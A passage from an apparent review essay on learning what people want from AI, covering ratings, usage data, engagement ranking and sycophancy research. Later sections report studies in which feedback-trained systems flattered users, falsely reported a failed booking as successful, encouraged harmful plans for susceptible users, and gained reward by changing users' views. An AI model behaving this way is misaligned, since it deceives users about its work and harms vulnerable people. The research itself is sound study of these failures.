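| Standard model | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | 262 characters |

The version with the description did worse in choices and rankings, but this may partly reflect length, because it also wrote the shortest responses. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57, and after the researchers adjusted for length, the disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. The result is therefore weak evidence that telling a model what someone wants makes it worse. It mainly shows that a short description did little for a small model, and it is little evidence of whether the wishes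 were sincere.

When Kirk and colleagues held answer length constant, participants still gave higher ratings to specific, tailored answers and, less strongly, to flattering ones. The version with a personal component also kept some of its lead over the standard model, but its advantage over the version trained on everyone's ratings was small throughout.

### Wanting the truth and recognizing it

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the statements that all 1,500 PRISM participants wrote in 2023. Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49 percent, and nothing else reached 25 percent. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus with sources, some wanted every side of an issue so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought AI systems suppressed. Many also asked for an AI that admits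 when it doesn't know. The same answer about a disputed vaccine could satisfy the people who wanted expert consensus and annoy the others, even though they had all asked for the truth.

People also disagreed about whether an AI should seem human. Of those who mentioned it, 57 percent were in favor and 33 percent against. Many attached conditions, such as never sounding human "unless otherwise asked". The percentages are rough because the answers were quick, averaging 40 words, and two people coding the same statements agreed only moderately. People may also have left out qualities they took for granted.

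The researchers then read and fact-checked 50 random PRISM conversations. Of 12 responses that made factual claims, nine contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most errors. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but it isn't surprising, since most errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles by real authors. But one user who knew a lot about Italian comics tested a model repeatedly and caught it inventing things.

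Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. They gave several language models hidden instructions to sound either unsure or authoritative, then paid workers to mark whether each response contained a factual error. They told the workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and carefully checked a sample themselves. The table excludes refusals.

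| Hidden instruction | Responses workers marked as containing a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each instruction, so the differences between their three figures could be partly chance. They also hoped for a particular result, which may have biased their checks. But the workers missed so many errors in assertive responses that neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap.

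Workers also gave assertive responses higher scores for overall quality, though this may be because good responses sound more assured. In PRISM-X, taking clear positions rather than hedging had no detectable effect on people's ratings once the researchers accounted for length and other traits. Confidence may therefore hide errors more than it directly pleases people.

A person can want accurate answers and be unable to tell which answer is accurate. Her slider setting depends only on what she wants, but her rating also depends on what she notices. This would explain why the priorities in PRISM matched other people's perceptions, since other people can make the same mistakes. Asking her more carefully about her values would not help her spot a wrong number, so someone has to check the facts or show her the result of a check before she rates.

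### Cars for other people

In self-driving car surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, participants approved of cars that sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, and wanted other people to buy them. For themselves, they preferred a car that protected its passengers. Both the approval and the reluctance to buy were answers to hypothetical questions, so the surveys cannot show that people say one thing and do another.

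The two answers are consistent. A woman crossing the street is safer if other people's cars spare pedestrians, and when she drives, she is safer if her own car protects her. She is much like the anglers who all want a stream restored but would each rather that others paid. Her approval also resembles what Sagoff called a citizen's judgment, while her choice of car is a consumer's. However, free riding does not explain why participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars that spare pedestrians. A law would bind everyone else too, which should appeal to someone who worries only about being alone in making the sacrifice.

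AI refusals may present a similar dilemma. PRISM participants rated safety as important but gave refusals lower ratings. A person might want an AI to refuse dangerous requests from strangers and still resent it when it refuses hers. But she may also be objecting to refusals that protect nobody. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote people who complained that an AI had flagged their own fiction or refused to help rehearse a difficult conversation with a parent. Ratings alone are not enough to distinguish these complaints from a wish to be the exception. A researcher would have to show people the same refusal in their own conversation and in a stranger's.

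### How is this different from hypothetical bias?

A rating is itself a stated response, and the person giving it may be polite, careless or wrong. When a slider and a rating disagree, there is no special reason to treat the rating as the true preference. Chen and colleagues and Chung and colleagues nevertheless describe ratings and choices between passages as revealed preferences, which makes their results sound like hypothetical bias, the gap between stated and real payments. In PRISM-X, people's scores and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the favorite only 69 percent of the time, so a general statement made long before is unlikely to predict either one perfectly.

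Participants also don't pay for what they say they want. They can call every attribute important without giving anything up, and 33 of the 1,396 people in Chen and colleagues' sample gave all seven the same score. PRISM-X participants did state the most they would pay each week for each version of the model, up to $10. Under the procedure the researchers used, a random price is drawn and the person buys only if it is no higher than their stated maximum. This makes stating the true maximum the best strategy when the money is real, but these payments were hypothetical. People bid 43 cents more for the version with a personal component than for the standard model. Their bids and ratings agreed on the favorite 72 percent of the time, but that doesn't rule out exaggeration in both. Kirk and colleagues recommend that future studies use real stakes.

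Ratings do have consequences, though, even if raters don't think about them. In the original PRISM study, a high score decided which model the participant would talk to next. The ratings were also used to train two of the models that returning participants talked to in 2025. When raters can choose any number on a scale, this influence can encourage them to exaggerate, as it can with open-ended questions about payment. A rater who wants her favorite to win could give it 100 and everything else 1, whatever she thinks of the others. Kirk and colleagues trained their models only on which response had the higher score, which removes the benefit of exaggerating the gap but also discards any honest information about its size.

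Much of a rating's effect falls on people other than the rater. A taxpayer who votes for a program to prevent oil spills will bear part of its cost, but a rater who rewards a confident answer without checking it may lose nothing, while other users of the trained model get more such answers. Charging her money would give her a reason to consider what an answer is worth to her, but no new reason to consider how it affects other users.

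## What can behavior not reveal about what people want?

If a rating is only another kind of statement, a developer might do better to ignore what people say and watch what they do. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines boasting to a friend about his love of composers and concertos. The friend opens Stafford's Spotify account and finds that he spent 847 hours in the past year listening to Taylor Swift. Most people would treat the listening history as better evidence of his taste than what he said.

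There are good reasons to trust what people do over what they say. A woman who pays $20 a month for a chatbot gives up whatever else the money would have bought, while calling it "very useful" in a survey requires no such sacrifice. After a hundred conversations, she also knows how often it makes mistakes, which a rater can't learn from one answer. Behavior is also harder to fake, since she would have to keep using the chatbot to pretend she liked it. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Murray Rothbard used the term "demonstrated preference" for the idea that people's actual choices show what they value most.

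The argument for relying on behavior is strongest when people choose privately and often, soon see the results, and bear most of the consequences themselves. If a programmer has used two coding assistants for months and keeps only one, her choice is probably better evidence of what she wants than anything she would write in a questionnaire. Other choices are less informative. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives the example of someone who joins a riot against the government only because staying out of it seems dangerous. An employee whose manager counts how often the staff use AI has a similar reason to open a chatbot.

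Even choices with serious consequences can be hard to interpret. Economists have long estimated how much people value their lives from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) point out that these jobs differ from safe ones in other ways, that the people who take them are not typical, and that most people are bad at judging small changes in the risk of death. They also mention people who believe life is priceless but don't wear a seatbelt. For their own study, they asked Americans to choose between two imaginary life stories at a time, which is a stated-preference method.

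### One hour a night, three sets of wants

A person's choices depend on his beliefs, alternatives, habits and self-control as well as on what he wants. Suppose Frank, Pavel and Joe each spend an hour every night talking to a chatbot about their problems. The table shows how much each man would value three ways of spending the evening if he thought it over calmly, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | An hour with the chatbot | Ten minutes with the chatbot | An hour with a counselor |
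|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Pavel | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Joe | 3 | 7 | 2 |

The developer's logs are the same for Frank, Pavel and Joe, who all talk to a chatbot but want different things. Frank is doing what he most wants to do and needs no change. Pavel would much rather see a counselor, but the waiting list is six months long, and he needs help finding one. Joe means to stop after ten minutes, but the chatbot ends every reply with a question and he keeps answering, so he needs a conversation that ends. The log could also be the same for a man who wrongly believed that a psychologist was reading his messages, or for one who once needed the conversations and now has them out of habit.

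The developer could learn more by changing the circumstances. If a counselor became available, Pavel would leave. If the app let users set a time limit in the morning, Joe would set one. But Joe's two choices would then conflict, and the developer would have to decide which one shows what he wants. Trusting the morning choice seems natural, but Joe could be too strict with himself in the morning and really enjoy the conversation at night, and the developer can't tell from the log which choice to trust.

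### Wants and mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this problem. They studied *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an AI system watches a person act and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. The reward function R contains what she wants, and a *planner* p turns those wants into actions, with all her skill, biases and mistakes. If π is a complete list of what she would do in every situation, the pair fits her behavior whenever

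p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer would not help. Even then, for any reward function at all, some planner produces exactly the behavior observed. Joe's nightly hour, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

| What Joe wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes with the chatbot | Well in the morning, badly at night |
| Exactly what he does | Perfectly |
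| The opposite of what he does | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | He would do the same whatever he wanted |

Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the pair, and found that this does not help. A programmer who has the list of Joe's actions can produce any of the last three descriptions with a few more lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The first description, which most people would accept, needs additional detail about when Joe's self-control fails and by how much. Reversing both the wants and the planner in that description barely lengthens it, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposite.

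The usual formula for learning from choices shows how the reversal works. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, AI researchers commonly assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. If U is the value of an option to the person and β is how reliably she chooses well, then for two options

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β × (U(A) − U(B)))

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with β added. Changing the sign of both β and U leaves the probability exactly the same. A woman who usually picks what she likes is therefore indistinguishable from one who usually picks what she hates. Researchers assume that β is positive because they believe people mostly pursue what they want, and no record of choices could have told them so.

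Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a *normative assumption*, and inference is impossible without one. The most common one, noisy rationality, treats mistakes as random, so a mistake that Joe repeats every night counts as strong evidence that he wants to make it. Some researchers instead assume a specific kind of error, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences. Researchers can also study people on tasks where their goal is already known, learn what errors they make, and assume they make similar errors elsewhere.

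Despite this result, it may still be possible to infer what people want from their behavior. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions they did not learn by observation. They also proved only that the strange explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language, and conjectured that the sensible one is complex. Still, the proof shows that a developer who trains on usage logs has made an assumption about users' mistakes, even if nobody wrote it down.

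Asking people does not avoid the problem, because answering a question is also behavior. If Joe says he wishes he had stopped after ten minutes, this is evidence about what he wants only if we assume that he usually means what he says. That assumption is more plausible than assuming he wants whatever he does at midnight, but the earlier evidence on hypothetical answers and constructed preferences shows that it often fails too.

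### Can a preference just be a pattern of choice?

Some economists would say that there is nothing to learn about what people want beyond what they choose. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces this view to Paul Samuelson, who set out in 1938 to rid economics of utility, which nobody could observe. In its strongest form, the theory holds that a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices. If Joe chooses to spend an hour with the chatbot, then by definition he prefers to.

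In a 1977 passage reprinted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Amartya Sen objected that economists expect a single ranking of options to describe a person's choices, her interests, her welfare and her idea of what should be done. He wrote that a person "must be a bit of a fool" if she sees no difference between these.

Sen's main example of the difference is commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his distinction between a person who feels sick at the thought of others being tortured and one who feels no worse off but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it. Sen called the first reaction sympathy and the second commitment, which "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare." A novelist might refuse to use a chatbot because she believes its developer treated other writers unfairly, even though it would save her hours of work. If the developer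 looked only at usage, it would conclude that the chatbot was worth nothing to her.

Sen also described a polite guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. Judging by his choices alone, he prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. This seems inconsistent only if the observer doesn't know that taking the last apple is considered impolite.

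Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that the theory can survive such cases if economists concede that they must consider people's beliefs when describing the options. In one of her examples, a woman eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An economist should record that she chose avocado cream, and should not predict that she will order wasabi tomorrow. In general, the description should include a feature if believing it present or absent would change the person's choice. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are then different options, so the guest is consistent. Preference can still mean choice, and economists can still predict what people will do without committing to a psychological explanation.

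Beck replies that this brings preferences back under another name. A diner may believe many things about an apple, but only those she cares about will affect whether she takes it. To know which beliefs to include in the description, the economist has to know what she cares about, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

Beck's reply is persuasive, but a developer doesn't need to settle the dispute. Thoma's approach may be enough for someone who only wants to predict how long Joe will talk tonight. It is designed not to address why he talks, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a longer conversation would be good for him.

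### Wishes about other people's AI

Some wants, like the wish for a distant coast to stay clean, do not show in behavior. People can have such wishes about AI too. A woman with no children might want chatbots never to encourage a teenager to stop eating, but she uses a chatbot only for spreadsheets and will never see the conversations she is worried about. Her usage will stay the same whether the developer fixes the problem or makes it worse, so a system trained on her behavior would learn only about her spreadsheets. The drivers who wanted other people to buy cars that spare pedestrians also had a wish of this kind, since they could not express it through their own purchases.

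She could act on her wish by canceling her subscription or giving money to a campaign. But one canceled subscription will hardly influence the developer, and she would lose a tool she finds useful. Donations are open to free riding, like the Montana anglers' gifts. If she does cancel, the developer can't tell whether she objected to how it treats teenagers or found a cheaper product.

It is less clear how much such wishes should count. One person wants chatbots to protect other people's children, and another wants them to refuse to discuss atheism with anyone. Both wishes concern conversations the person will never see. Someone has to decide whether either wish is a good reason to restrict what strangers can do, and survey results can't settle that. A developer who relies on behavior doesn't avoid this decision either, because Carson's point about regulators who leave out a harm also applies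 here.

### Use without endorsement

When people give in to temptation, they produce plenty of behavioral data, but it can be misleading about what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl out of kindness, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In the paper's model, the platform's only goal is to make users happy, so the harm comes from misreading behavior rather than from greed.

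In the model, each user has a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. After each item, such as a video, the thoughtful side still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability p of triggering an impulse that carries the user straight to the next one, whatever the thoughtful side wants. It follows that

average session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

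The first term is the number of items the user wanted, and the second is the number she watched only on impulse. Suppose a wanted item is worth 2 to her, and the time spent on any item would be worth 1 elsewhere. The table shows what happens when the platform changes its content.

| Content | q | p | Items wanted | Items watched on impulse | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
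| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

More worthwhile content and more tempting content both raise the session length from 5 items to 9, but the worthwhile content nearly doubles the user's benefit, while the tempting content removes most of it. A platform that measures only session length will rate them as equally successful. An approval button might not help, because a user can click it on impulse too.

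The last row shows why heavy users sometimes quit overnight. In the model, the user's thoughtful side decides whether to open the app and correctly predicts how the session will go. As the content becomes more tempting, sessions get longer until she expects opening the app to leave her worse off, and then she stops using it. Whether people come back is therefore better evidence of what they want than how long they stay. Real people may also open an app out of habit, which would make return visits less informative than in the model.

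Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful side's preferences as the person's real ones, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann discuss. The assumption is reasonable when the choice is whether to eat potato chips, but a man who regrets every evening he did not spend working may be a poor judge of his own leisure. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against assuming that everything immediately appealing is bad for people.

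Experiments give the assumption some support. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song reported in 2022 that people used their phones substantially less when they could limit their own future screen time, as Joe would with his timer. Someone who wanted every minute would have no reason to set a limit. Setting a limit is also behavior, but people choose it for later, when the next item is not already on the screen.

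### Products that people would rather nobody had

A timer might solve Joe's problem, but it would not help a student who uses TikTok because everyone she knows is on it. In a *collective trap*, each person has good reason to use a product even though many users would prefer it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for such traps in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), using incentivized experiments, where participants' answers can have real consequences for them.

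The experiments covered TikTok and Instagram and involved more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers measured what access was worth to each student while others kept using the platform, what it was worth when fewer people on campus used it, and how students valued switching it off for everyone on campus, including themselves. Their summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives these averages for students who used TikTok:

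| What happens for four weeks | What users would pay |
|---|---|
| The student keeps access, and others keep using TikTok | $55 for access |
| The student keeps access, but fewer others on campus use it | $39 for access |
| Everyone on campus loses access, including the student | $24 to make this happen |

When the researchers included students who did not use TikTok, the average payment to switch it off rose to $43. The results for Instagram were similar.

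The answers are consistent because they compare TikTok with different alternatives. A user is $55 better off on TikTok than she would be as the only one without it, and another $24 better off if nobody on campus has it. Being the only one without it is therefore $79 worse for her than a campus without TikTok. An economist who saw only that she would pay $55 to stay on TikTok would count this as a benefit of the platform, when most or all of it may be the value of not being left out. When the researchers asked students why they used a platform they wished everyone would lose, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Some mentioned addiction, so a student can stay on a platform both because it is tempting and because everyone else is on it.

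Ordinary behavior could not have revealed this, because no student can switch off TikTok for a whole campus. The researchers had to offer that choice, and most students had to imagine what a campus without TikTok would be like. Some may have been willing to pay because they disapprove of how others spend their time, as Sagoff's citizens might, rather than because they expected to be happier. The amounts also apply to only four weeks on one campus, and a student's friends elsewhere would still have had the app. These are reasons to doubt the exact amounts, but a user who simply liked TikTok would not have paid to lose it.

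The same could happen with AI. If most of a class uses a chatbot to polish essays, a student who would prefer that nobody used one may still do so to avoid a worse grade. If an employer raises its targets because most of the staff now work with AI, the remaining workers have to use it to keep up. Bursztyn and colleagues note that in a trap, a company can increase demand by making life harder for people who don't use its product, without improving the product. Usage would then rise as people became worse off, and a developer who treated usage as a measure of what people want would take the increase as a reason to continue.

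## What happens when AI is trained on approval and use?

Social media companies tuned their systems to users' reactions before chatbot developers did. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of user engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it.

### Tweets people reacted to and tweets they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets Twitter's ranking chose with the tweets users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. The table shows how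 the ranked tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Ranked tweets compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a rival political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

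According to users, the ranking did barely better than no selection, and it did worse than no selection on politics. But Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it. A company that looked only at time spent would have considered the ranking a clear success.

The researchers then simulated a timeline based on what users said they wanted. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the user wanted more like it, was indifferent or wanted less, and kept the ten highest. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's selection.

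This drawback may be avoidable. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead ranked the less hostile tweets higher in a tie, hostile tweets became much rarer and readers did not see more of their own side. The pool was also small, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of it, so it may have contained few polite tweets from opponents. Still, the simulation is a reason not to assume that stated preferences are always the more high-minded ones, because people can sincerely want a timeline that leaves out their opponents.

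### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions."

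The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely made the shift toward sycophancy larger. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account reports a test of the click data alone, so the episode is only moderate evidence that approval clicks were the cause.

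OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model update illustrates how developers can miss the problem. Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they mostly worried about its tone and style, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

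The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The new reward encouraged much the same reactions, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the trial. The results could confirm that users liked the update, but they weren't an independent check on whether users were right to like it.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let behavior problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction."

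### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how flattery affects people, which OpenAI's accounts do not. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half of them got a chatbot that approved of what they had done, and the others got one that disapproved.

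In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read one AI response, which either took the writer's side or agreed with the voters. The table shows the effect of taking the writer's side, in points on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
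| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Wish to use the AI again for such questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologize, and they wanted more of it. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of participants apologized or admitted fault after disapproving advice, compared with 50 percent after approving advice. People often described the approving AI as "objective" or "fair," so many did not realize that they were getting flattery. Telling people that a response came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgment.

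The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chats, one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), a preprint with the same title. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of unfair criticism. Nobody knew who had really been at fault in the live chats, so people who became less sure of themselves were not necessarily wiser. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point because outsiders had already judged them. In both experiments, people reported whether they intended to return, but nobody checked whether they did.

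In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. Three had different sets of instructions, and the fourth, an ordinary assistant included for comparison, had none. In a standard test, they measured how often each version still gave the correct answer after a user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

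| Version | Correct after repeated pushback | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Told to be supportive and gentle | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Told to agree even against the facts | 8.7% | +0.52 |

People were least satisfied with the accuracy-first version and found it the least respectful, although it was instructed to be polite. But neither flattering version got significantly better ratings than the ordinary one. This suggests that users penalize resistance more than they reward extra flattery. One possible reason is that the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated opinions 72 to 80 percent of the time.

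The accuracy scores came from a different task, so participants were not knowingly choosing wrong answers. The instructions changed both the assistant's manner and its willingness to disagree. If people objected mainly to the manner, a developer could fix the problem without giving up accuracy.

### Does approval cause the flattery?

The usual explanation for sycophancy goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published in 2023. They found that all five AI assistants they tested were sycophantic, and that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic response. If raters reward agreement, a system trained on their ratings should learn to agree.

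Later work complicates this explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. They used an AI grader on three sets of human preferences to judge how far each response sided with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots' answers, voters preferred the more agreeable response in 28.4 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8 percent. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable. The 8.6-point gap is small, and some of it came from cases where the user was right.

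The gap grew to 23.4 points when Chatbot Arena users made moral claims that the grader judged invalid. Researchers designed another dataset, Community Alignment, to study differences in values, using raters from five countries. Its gap for such claims was −2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response. People therefore don't always reward flattery. But Chatbot Arena had by far the largest gap of the three datasets for these claims, and its raters were ordinary users judging answers to their own messages, as ChatGPT's users do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down.

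Flattery can also begin before any training on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Once the models had been trained to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

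The result depends partly on what counts as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish between following a hint in the question and backing down in conversation. Models that had only learned to continue text leaned toward an answer when the question included a line such as "I think the answer is B." But they mostly kept their own answer when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model with further training was more likely to back down.

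Yao and colleagues also show why counting how often a model changes its answer can be a misleading measure of sycophancy. Suppose one model favors its own answer over the user's by 2 points and another by 1 point, and a user's hint reduces both leads by 1.5 points. Only the second model changes its answer, although the hint influenced both equally. A model can therefore appear less sycophantic just because training made it more confident.

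These studies show that human approval isn't the only source of sycophancy, but they don't rule it out as one source. Neither examined a system trained on reactions from its own users, as the GPT-4o update was. Earlier preferences can also reach a new model through the example answers it is trained on, since OpenAI says that some of its example answers come from existing models. If raters' approval made those models sycophantic, a new model trained to imitate them would learn sycophancy without any new ratings.

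As of late 2026, AI systems vary greatly in how much they flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, and the models went along with between 0.18 and 47.88 percent of them. The 14 did not include the strongest models of late 2026, but the low end of the range shows that developers can largely avoid flattery, at least in tests.

Adding a short profile of the user just before the message made every model more agreeable, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points. The models agreed without good reason in 34 percent of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and in 14 percent when the user seemed open to it.

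### Finding the users who will approve

A system that can tell users apart can treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training rewards this. Their training method learned from individual responses marked good or bad, like thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. They used other language models to simulate users because training on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical.

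When every simulated user rewarded a bad response, the system learned to give it. In one task, it tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it themselves, so the system learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In conversations modeled on therapy, it learned to encourage harmful plans because the simulated users approved.

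Most real users would not approve of such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2 percent. The system still learned to encourage this small group while giving the other users sound advice. If 98 of 100 users approve of sound advice and the other two approve only of encouragement, a system that treats everyone alike can get at most 98 approvals. A system that recognizes the two and encourages only them can get all 100, so training favors it even though nobody intended it to single anyone out.

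The system identified these users from background descriptions, which usually suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The result held even when the descriptions left this out. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may have similar clues. Paid raters are harder to single out because the system usually has no information about them.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language gave little warning. Training hardly changed the systems' scores, and when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the change disappeared. The researchers also used another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the system stopped reporting false bookings and instead began to talk users out of traveling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

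The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products, because the researchers wrote the users' traits, decided what the users would reward, and chose situations where they expected trouble. But the argument requires only that a few people reward responses that are bad for them and that the system can identify those people. Both seem likely for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

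### When the system changes the person

So far, the users' preferences have stayed fixed while the system learned to satisfy or exploit them. But Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation can change how someone sees a quarrel. If such changes affect later ratings, training on those ratings can create a loop:

1. A woman describes a quarrel, and the chatbot tells her she was right.
2. She becomes surer that she was right and comes to expect agreement.
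3. She approves of answers that agree with her and marks down those that don't.
4. The developer trains the next version on her reactions, and it agrees more often.
5. She rates the new version higher, and the developer takes this as proof of improvement.

The fifth step makes the loop hard to notice because the data come from people whose standards the system has helped shape. The experiments on advice support parts of the first three steps, and the GPT-4o episode resembles the last two, but none of these studies followed the same users through all five steps.

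Something similar may happen on Twitter. Milli and colleagues note that users tend to follow accounts that the ranking shows them, so over time the ranking also influences the timeline of latest tweets, which the researchers had used for comparison. There is also evidence against lasting effects. In 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported that changing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on users' hostility toward political opponents over periods of up to three months. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often their four assistants changed people's opinions.

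Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain with a simple model why a system might gain by changing people. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each later one at +100. If showing him none is worth 0, then n conspiracy theories in a row earn a total of

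−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

| Conspiracy theories shown | Total, by Bob's view at the time | Total, by Bob's original view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 |

From the third reaction on, a system that adds up Bob's reactions scores higher by converting him. It doesn't need a plan to deceive him, because changing his mind is one way to raise the score. A system that considers only his next reaction wouldn't convert him in this example, but Carroll and colleagues show that looking only a short way ahead can encourage other kinds of influence.

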